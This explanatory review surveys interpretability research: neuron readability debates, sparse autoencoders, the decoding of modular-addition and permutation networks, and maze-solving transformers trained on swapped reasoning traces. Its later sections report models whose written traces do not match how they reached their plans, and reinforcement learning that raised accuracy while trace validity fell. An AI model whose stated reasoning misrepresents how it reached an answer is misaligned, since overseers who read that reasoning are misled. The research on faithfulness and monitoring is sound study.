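The remaining variation can matter a great deal. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), when researchers replace a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's copy, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers takes several autoencoders, which could make this worse. Bushnaq thinks that reporting the loss on a linear scale hid the problem in papers. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far more serious than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the loss gets harder to reduce as it falls.

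The list of features that a sparse autoencoder finds isn't unique. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and the method doesn't determine the right level of detail. Sparse autoencoders also find readable features in networks with random weights, so readability alone is weak evidence that the trained network uses a feature.

### The claim that neurons were readable all along

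In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples of polysemantic neurons, some of which he had helped to find. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If that is right, the neuron responds to one feature, which people had described in the wrong terms.

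The main evidence for superposition in Inception v1 was a group of connected neurons in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers inferred that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron takes that combination as input and knows of no other published example with the same structure.

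Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with newer architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were interpretable, but 99% to 100% of the new version's were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron handled many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for different cars. If superposition were the network's response to a lack of neurons, the smallest versions should have packed unrelated things together instead. This experiment is probably the strongest evidence in the essay because it varies the number of neurons directly, but it covers only one family of image networks.

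For language models the evidence is less direct. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about nine in ten neuron *poles* mainly do one thing, often alongside a few minor, related uses. About 7% had two related jobs, and the audit left only 2% to 4% unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, the activation is the product of two quantities:

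activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the gate and up values are two different weighted sums of the input. If the gate is 4 and up is 3, the activation is SiLU(4) × 3, or about 11.8, and changing up to −3 makes it about −11.8. The neuron multiplies this activation by a fixed output vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions.

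That is a good reason to examine the poles separately, but doing so also makes neurons look more specialized. In the three-feature example, three of the four poles respond to a single feature each, even though the features are in superposition. The positive pole of the first neuron responds only to feature 1, and its negative pole responds to two features. One pole of the second neuron responds only to feature 2, and the other only to feature 3. Real networks might pack many more features into each neuron, in which case separating the poles would help much less.

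The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron that Cammarata describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this expansion to related inputs *recursive generalization* and counts it as one job with extensions. A rater who saw only the end result might count two. The estimate also depends on how weak an activation the raters consider. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. For these reasons, Cammarata presents the percentages as a rough guide.

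Earlier results were much lower. By Cammarata's account, in 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of a job have all changed since then, so the jump to 90% doesn't reflect a change in neurons alone.

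### Tests of what neurons do

In a technical companion to the essay, Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata tested whether the network uses neurons as their labels suggest. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts, the loss on text rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the most positive 3% and most negative 3% of its activations.

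Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one whose effects far outweighed the others', though some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the alternative passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. The simulated values repaired 73% of the ablation damage that this method could possibly repair. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a strongly active neuron contributes, but miss a noticeable part.

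The sparsity result looks less impressive across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, so a person would have more to follow in tracing one prediction. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

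The same group noted that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active on every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, not 7.8%. Bushnaq's point about the loss also applies here, because a 2.9% rise in a strong model's loss may reflect a larger drop in ability than it appears to. None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but on 28 November inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test it.

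Neurons still compare well with the main alternative, sparse autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that explanations using MLP neurons need no more components than explanations using these features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. Neurons are also the model's own parts, so using them avoids the error that autoencoders introduce when they reconstruct a model's activations.

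### What a neuron adds to the output

Most research on polysemantic neurons examines what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute instead. Shone and Dunlap translated neurons' output vectors into tokens with a tool called the J-lens, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

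One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John". The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, and an automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron, for example, serves two unrelated facts, and seeing it fire doesn't reveal which one the model is retrieving. The result does show that unrelated inputs often lead to a single coherent output, so a list of a neuron's inputs can make it seem less coherent than it is.

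The result for facts was similar. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons that people can still interpret individually.

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers selected neurons for practical tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which is further evidence that their outputs have the effects that people attribute to them.

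### What remains in dispute

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that noise from interference would build up if every layer stored features in overlapping directions, and the extra features would probably not be worth the correction required. On this view, sparse autoencoders could be the wrong tool for MLP neurons but a reasonable one for the residual stream.

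Other researchers doubt that the new results change much. In *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

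The choice of text may also make neurons seem easier to interpret than they are. One purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may fail in those situations, and a rare second role is easy to miss in a sample.

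Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) prioritizes research that could help safety work within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning.

### Training a network to have simpler circuits

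Another approach is to train the network in a way that makes its neurons less likely to respond to unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

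To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. To remove a part, they held its activation at its average value, so it could no longer carry information about the input. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general text.

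The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to follow by hand. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts a matching mark. Ablating the circuit's few connections ruins the model's performance on the task, so the explanation describes parts that the model uses.

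Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Using larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is very few for a language model. Even in the small models, they could only partly explain the circuits for harder tasks, such as keeping track of a variable's type.

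## How an opaque network for modular addition was decoded

The quotation-mark circuit was easy to follow partly because its developers had forced most weights to zero. Researchers have also decoded ordinary dense networks, though so far mainly very small ones. The best-known case is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained this transformer and worked out how it computes the answer.

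The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on the test pairs then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

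The network had clearly learned a general method, but nothing in its weights resembled counting or carrying digits. The activations of individual neurons rose and fell regularly as either input increased. Nanda and colleagues analysed this pattern with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The *embedding*, a table that assigns 128 numbers to each input symbol, consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the input runs through all 113 values. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sixth could be read from the embedding, but the network hardly used it. A network may likewise hardly use a quantity that a probe finds in it.

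### The algorithm on a clock face

The method is easier to follow modulo 12, with a = 7 and b = 8. At frequency 1, each number has the position it has on a clock, at 30 degrees per hour. The angle for 7 is 210° and the angle for 8 is 240°. The embedding stores each angle as a cosine and a sine:

- 7 becomes (−0.866, −0.5)
- 8 becomes (−0.5, −0.866)

The network then needs the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. Two identities from school trigonometry give them:

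cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3. This is correct, since 7 + 8 = 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12, but the network finds the answer without computing 15.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The right answer gives an angle of zero and scores 1. Its neighbour 4 is 30° away and scores 0.866, so the right answer leads by only 0.134. A second frequency helps. At frequency 5 each hour counts for 150°, which moves 4 far away from 3:

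| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The neighbours' scores drop to 0, and the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answers, now 1 and 5, grows to 1. The same happens modulo 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

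### Evidence that the network uses the algorithm

Waves in the weights could have been a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues changed parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the MLP's ten directions for those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
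| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The ten directions are one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies. Without them, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.73. Removing everything else lowers the loss, so the rest of the MLP's output only adds small errors. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raises the loss significantly.

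The 433 neurons are 85% of the total, and a formula with a single frequency describes each well. The Fourier transform therefore does for this network what A⁻¹ did for the rewritten fruit network, except that the neurons here were already sorted by frequency. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so someone comparing the raw weights might easily have concluded that the networks had nothing in common.

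The explanation also helped show how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the output of earlier versions of the network. This harmed performance on the training pairs starting with versions from about 1,400 passes through the data, so the network was beginning to use the waves by then. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 9,400 passes, while a penalty on large weights was removing what remained of the memorised answers. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

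### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and argued that very similar networks use a different procedure. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply, because a weight that depends on one input can scale a value from another. The others had constant attention, which only adds the inputs. The clock needs products such as cos A cos B, so Zhong and colleagues expected it to be harder to learn with constant attention.

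The networks with constant attention learned what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on the circle. For 7 and 8 the midpoint is (−0.683, −0.683), at an angle of 225°. That is half of 210° + 240°, so the network still has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), one version computes

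(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2) = (0, 0.966)

This points to 90°, the position of 3, but its length is slightly less than 1. The length depends on how far apart the inputs are. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the correct answers are 8 and 10. A pizza network needs several frequencies to tell such pairs apart. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it was 32.8% accurate, and with three circles it was 91.4% accurate.

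The two methods therefore predict different scores. At frequency k, with w = 2πk/59:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed constant attention into ordinary attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza formula to the clock formula.

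Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at each group's values just before ReLU. With either kind of attention, these values formed the flat disc that midpoints produce, even in the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of networks, found those with the two kinds of attention nearly indistinguishable, and concluded that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

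This doesn't overturn the ablation results, which showed that the network depends on the cosine and sine of a + b, but not how it obtains them. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons after ReLU, where the products of cosines do appear, and a nonlinearity can create products from a sum. For example, (cos A + cos B)² contains the term 2 cos A cos B. It is uncertain how much of the multiplication happens in the attention heads, to which Nanda and colleagues had attributed part of it.

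The MLP's part was also unclear for some time. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this didn't explain how the neurons do it. The 2024 paper's explanation is that the neurons together approximate an integral.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare what the proposed methods have in common to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the clock example, frequency 1 favours 2, 3 and 4, and frequency 5 favours 3, 8 and 10, so only 3 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers,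 and they prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. At this level of detail, the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, but anyone who wants to know what a particular attention head does still has to tell them apart.

### Rival accounts of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one after the other. Researchers also trained small networks to combine these rearrangements, and two teams explained the same kind of network differently.

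In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the clock idea to networks that combine rearrangements. Each rearrangement can be written as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them and checks the product against each candidate answer. The check uses the *trace*, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a rotation by angle θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, twice the clock's score.

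Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They argue that the neurons test simple facts about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when j = k. A neuron can test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, then subtracting the value for k from the value for j. The result is zero only if j = k. There are 25 such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, and together they identify the rearrangement. The sets of rearrangements that pass tests like these are called *cosets*.

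Stander and colleagues supported this with experiments on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, because matching values no longer cancelled. Flipping both signs left accuracy at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which detects any nonzero sum, cut the average loss from about two millionths to less than a billionth. The matrix account didn't predict that improvement, and Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for that account fits theirs equally well.

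Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results were in the same direction. An intervention that gives the predicted result may therefore rule out few of the alternatives.

According to Wu and colleagues, both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrix for each rearrangement reorders those vectors. This explains why the neurons seem to involve both matrices and cosets. They then tested the accounts by turning each into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy. Trying every input would always give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if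 it makes the proof faster than that.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The 50.4% average combines two different groups. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks lacked the structure the account describes, although they gave correct answers. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the program's assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. The coset account's 0% therefore doesn't show that its observations were wrong.

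### Why training produces waves

More recent work studies why training arrives at these solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that earlier research had not conclusively explained the whole learning process, and shows how a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it ends up with. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to every finite group and proves that each neuron almost surely settles on one *irreducible representation*, which for modular addition means a single frequency. In modular addition, the frequency that starts strongest in a neuron suppresses the others exponentially fast.

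The proof covers a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of using ReLU and is trained on every possible pair with an idealised version of gradient descent. It therefore doesn't cover the transformer that Nanda and colleagues decoded. But it makes it unlikely that researchers are reading the waves into the weights, because the waves follow from the training process and the structure of the task.

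### How far the result carries

This network is strong evidence that a component can look meaningless and still carry out an exact, understandable computation. The ablations support this whichever account of the multiplication is right. Related structure appears in other models. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron in a model trained on a more complex arithmetic task matches the theoretical wave for frequency 11 almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products of sines and cosines in a model that takes two numbers as images and draws the answer. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic.

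Researchers have less reason to expect that they could decode a whole language model this way. Even among networks trained on modular addition, the readable ones may be a minority. By a strict measure, the embeddings formed circles in only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and in between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of them to future work.

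Modular addition was also unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. Mathematicians already knew that waves are the natural way to describe it, so researchers had an obvious transform to try. The networks were small enough to test on every possible input. Stander and colleagues had the same advantages and still found the work difficult, and they recommend treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use many more circuits, and larger ones, for harder tasks. For most of what a language model does, such as summarising an article, nobody can list all the inputs or write a formula for the right output to compare with the network's activations.

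## Maze solvers trained on the wrong reasoning traces

Mazes are a middle case between modular addition and the reasoning text of a commercial language model, which no program can reliably check. A standard algorithm solves mazes, and a program can write out its steps as text. When a model writes a trace in the same format, a program can check every step.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on such traces. They trained others on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, and these models did about as well as the first ones on some kinds of maze and much better on others.

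### A search written out as text

Each maze is a 30×30 grid of free cells and walls. The model reads the start, the goal and the layout, and has to output a plan, which is a sequence of moves up, down, left or right. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal without hitting a wall, even if a shorter route exists.

The traces come from A* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. It gives each cell n a score:

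f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is an estimate of the steps left. In these experiments, h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows its steps back to recover the path.

The trace records each cell added to the open list as "create" and each cell moved to the closed list as "close", followed by the cell's coordinates, g and h. Suppose the start is (1, 1), the goal is (3, 1), and the start has two free neighbours. The cell (2, 1) is one step from the start and one from the goal, so its score is 2. The cell (0, 1) is one step from the start and three from the goal, so its score is 4. A* explores (2, 1) first, and this part of the trace reads:

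- create 2 1 c1 c1
- create 0 1 c1 c3
- close 2 1 c1 c1

The checker replays a trace on the actual maze. It rejects the whole trace as invalid if even one step refers to a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal, or that leads to a different path from the model's plan.

The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights, so they could not have learned sensible-looking reasoning from human text, as DeepSeek's models could. Valmeekam and colleagues trained each main model on 500,000 examples of one kind of maze. Some models learned from mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops and so only one direct route between any two cells. Others learned from mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier project,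 which have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. The tests used 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds, including cave-like "Drunkard" mazes that a random walk carves out of solid wall.

### Correct traces and swapped ones

Valmeekam and colleagues made the swapped training data by shuffling the traces among the problems. Each example kept its own maze and correct plan, but the trace between them recorded the search of a different maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved. Kruskal and DFS mazes, like Wilson mazes, have no loops.

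| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

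On Wilson mazes, adding correct traces to the training data raised accuracy from 10.0% to 79.9%, and adding swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They had learned to write a plausible search of some other maze and then, usually, a correct plan for the maze they were given. In most of these traces, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, and in about a third it was stepping into a wall.

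The 3.4-point lead of swapped traces on Wilson mazes could be due to chance. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained the Searchformer-style model on correct traces from different starting weights, its accuracy on the kind of maze it was trained on went from 56.2% to 64.9%. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. In the second pair of runs, the swapped-trace model solved 87.8% of Drunkard mazes and the correct-trace model solved 66.3%. There is no solutions-only result for Searchformer-style training, so it isn't clear how much either kind of trace helped there.

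### Why irrelevant traces might help

One possible reason is that writing a trace gives the model extra computation. Each token a transformer writes requires another pass through its layers, and later passes can use the activations from earlier ones. The model could make progress on the maze in its activations while the tokens describe something else. Some models do benefit from filler tokens with no content, such as rows of dots.

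The traces may also have helped during training. A swapped trace doesn't match its problem, but it is a correct search of a real maze, so it still shows which coordinates are next to each other and how the distance from the start grows with each step. Training only on solutions gives a model one short plan per maze, while a trace often adds more than a thousand tokens of practice with the grid. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the swapped models had both the extra tokens and the extra practice. Training a model on meaningless tokens of the same length would help separate them.

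Neither explanation accounts for swapped traces doing *better* than correct ones. Correct traces may teach a model to base its plan on its trace, so that an error in a long trace spoils the plan. A model trained on swapped traces gains nothing from relying on them, so errors in its trace would do no harm. This would fit the results on Drunkard mazes, but the experiments don't test it.

### Do models use their correct traces?

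The models trained on swapped traces show that traces didn't need correct content to produce the gain in accuracy. They don't show whether a different model, trained on correct traces, uses the content of those traces. Similarly, the accuracy of image networks with frozen random filters doesn't show that the trained filters in an ordinary network contribute nothing.

On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct plans came with valid traces. We would expect this if the model used its traces to plan, but it doesn't prove that the model did, because a model could find the path another way and still write a valid trace. A more direct test would be to change a step in a trace the model has just written and see whether the plan changes. Valmeekam and colleagues changed only the traces used in training.

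There is some evidence that the plan does not always follow from the trace. In about 8% of the Wilson model's responses across the five test sets, the trace followed the rules of A* throughout, but the plan was not the path the trace led to, so the trace was not a faithful account of where the plan came from.

Trace validity also fell as mazes got harder. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in this range, 87.9% of the model's correct plans had valid traces. The model solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those correct plans had valid traces.

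Some of this fall comes from the scoring, because a single wrong step makes a trace invalid and harder mazes have longer traces. Each step takes five tokens, so a trace in the middle of the training range has about 450 steps, and one in the hardest group has about 850. If each step has the same chance ε of an error, a trace of n steps is valid with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A validity of 87.9% over 450 steps implies an ε of about 0.03%, and at that rate 78% of the 850-step traces would be valid. The extra length therefore explains a drop from 88% to 78%, and the further drop to 52% means that the model made more errors per step on harder mazes. Even so, 52% validity over 850 steps corresponds to less than one error per thousand steps, so many of the invalid traces could be almost entirely right.

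### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues swapped increasing shares of the training traces for 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but with every trace swapped it matched or exceeded the accuracy with none swapped. If only correct content mattered, accuracy should have fallen steadily. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Put another way, a mixture makes it harder to learn how far to rely on a trace, because only some of the training traces lead to the plan.

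They also gave the main models further training with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces improved on Wilson mazes from 40.8% to 63.7%. Over the same period, the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. Multiplying the two figures shows where the improvement came from:

| Share of all test mazes | Before | After |
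|---|---|---|
| Wilson: correct plan, valid trace | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Wilson: correct plan, invalid trace | 4.5% | 30.5% |
| Searchformer-style: correct plan, valid trace | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Searchformer-style: correct plan, invalid trace | 10.6% | 50.4% |

All of the net gain came from correct plans with invalid traces. After this training, the most common first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which rose from 18% to 40% of all responses. A model would make this error if it skipped a cell's "create" step and later closed that cell, and the rest of its search could still be sound. The training may therefore have produced an abbreviated search that the checker rejects, or it may have weakened the connection between trace and plan, and the published error counts don't show which.

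Trace validity did not fall in every model. The Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its trace validity rose slightly, to 98.2%. The swapped Wilson model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, though none of its traces were valid. Rewarding correct answers therefore did not fix invalid traces, and it did not always reduce validity. One would expect this, since the reward does not depend on the traces.

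### Trace length and difficulty

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the common assumption that a long reasoning trace is a sign of a model working harder on a difficult problem. They compared the length of the Wilson model's traces with the length of A*'s trace for the same maze, which measures how much searching the maze requires. The rank correlation was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes.

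The researchers also gave the model 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in open space. A* solves these with very little searching, but the model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

The high correlation on familiar mazes is expected, because a model that copies A* correctly writes a trace as long as A*'s. The low correlation comes from the Searchformer-style mazes, none of which the model solved. Trace length was therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty only while the model was succeeding. A reader who has only the trace, and doesn't know whether the problem resembles the training data, can't tell whether the trace's length reflects the problem's difficulty.

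### Arithmetic problems that need the content

A later experiment by some of the same researchers had a very different result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on artificial word problems, such as working out how many organs are in a salt marsh from a chain of statements about its animals. A program can check every step here too. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the test problems up to 23. All arithmetic was modulo 23. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

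| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The model trained on swapped traces did slightly worse here than the one trained with no traces, so its 81.7% reflects problems short enough to solve without any. On longer problems it was close to always answering zero, while the model trained on correct traces still solved most of them. That difference is hard to explain unless that model uses the intermediate results it writes down.

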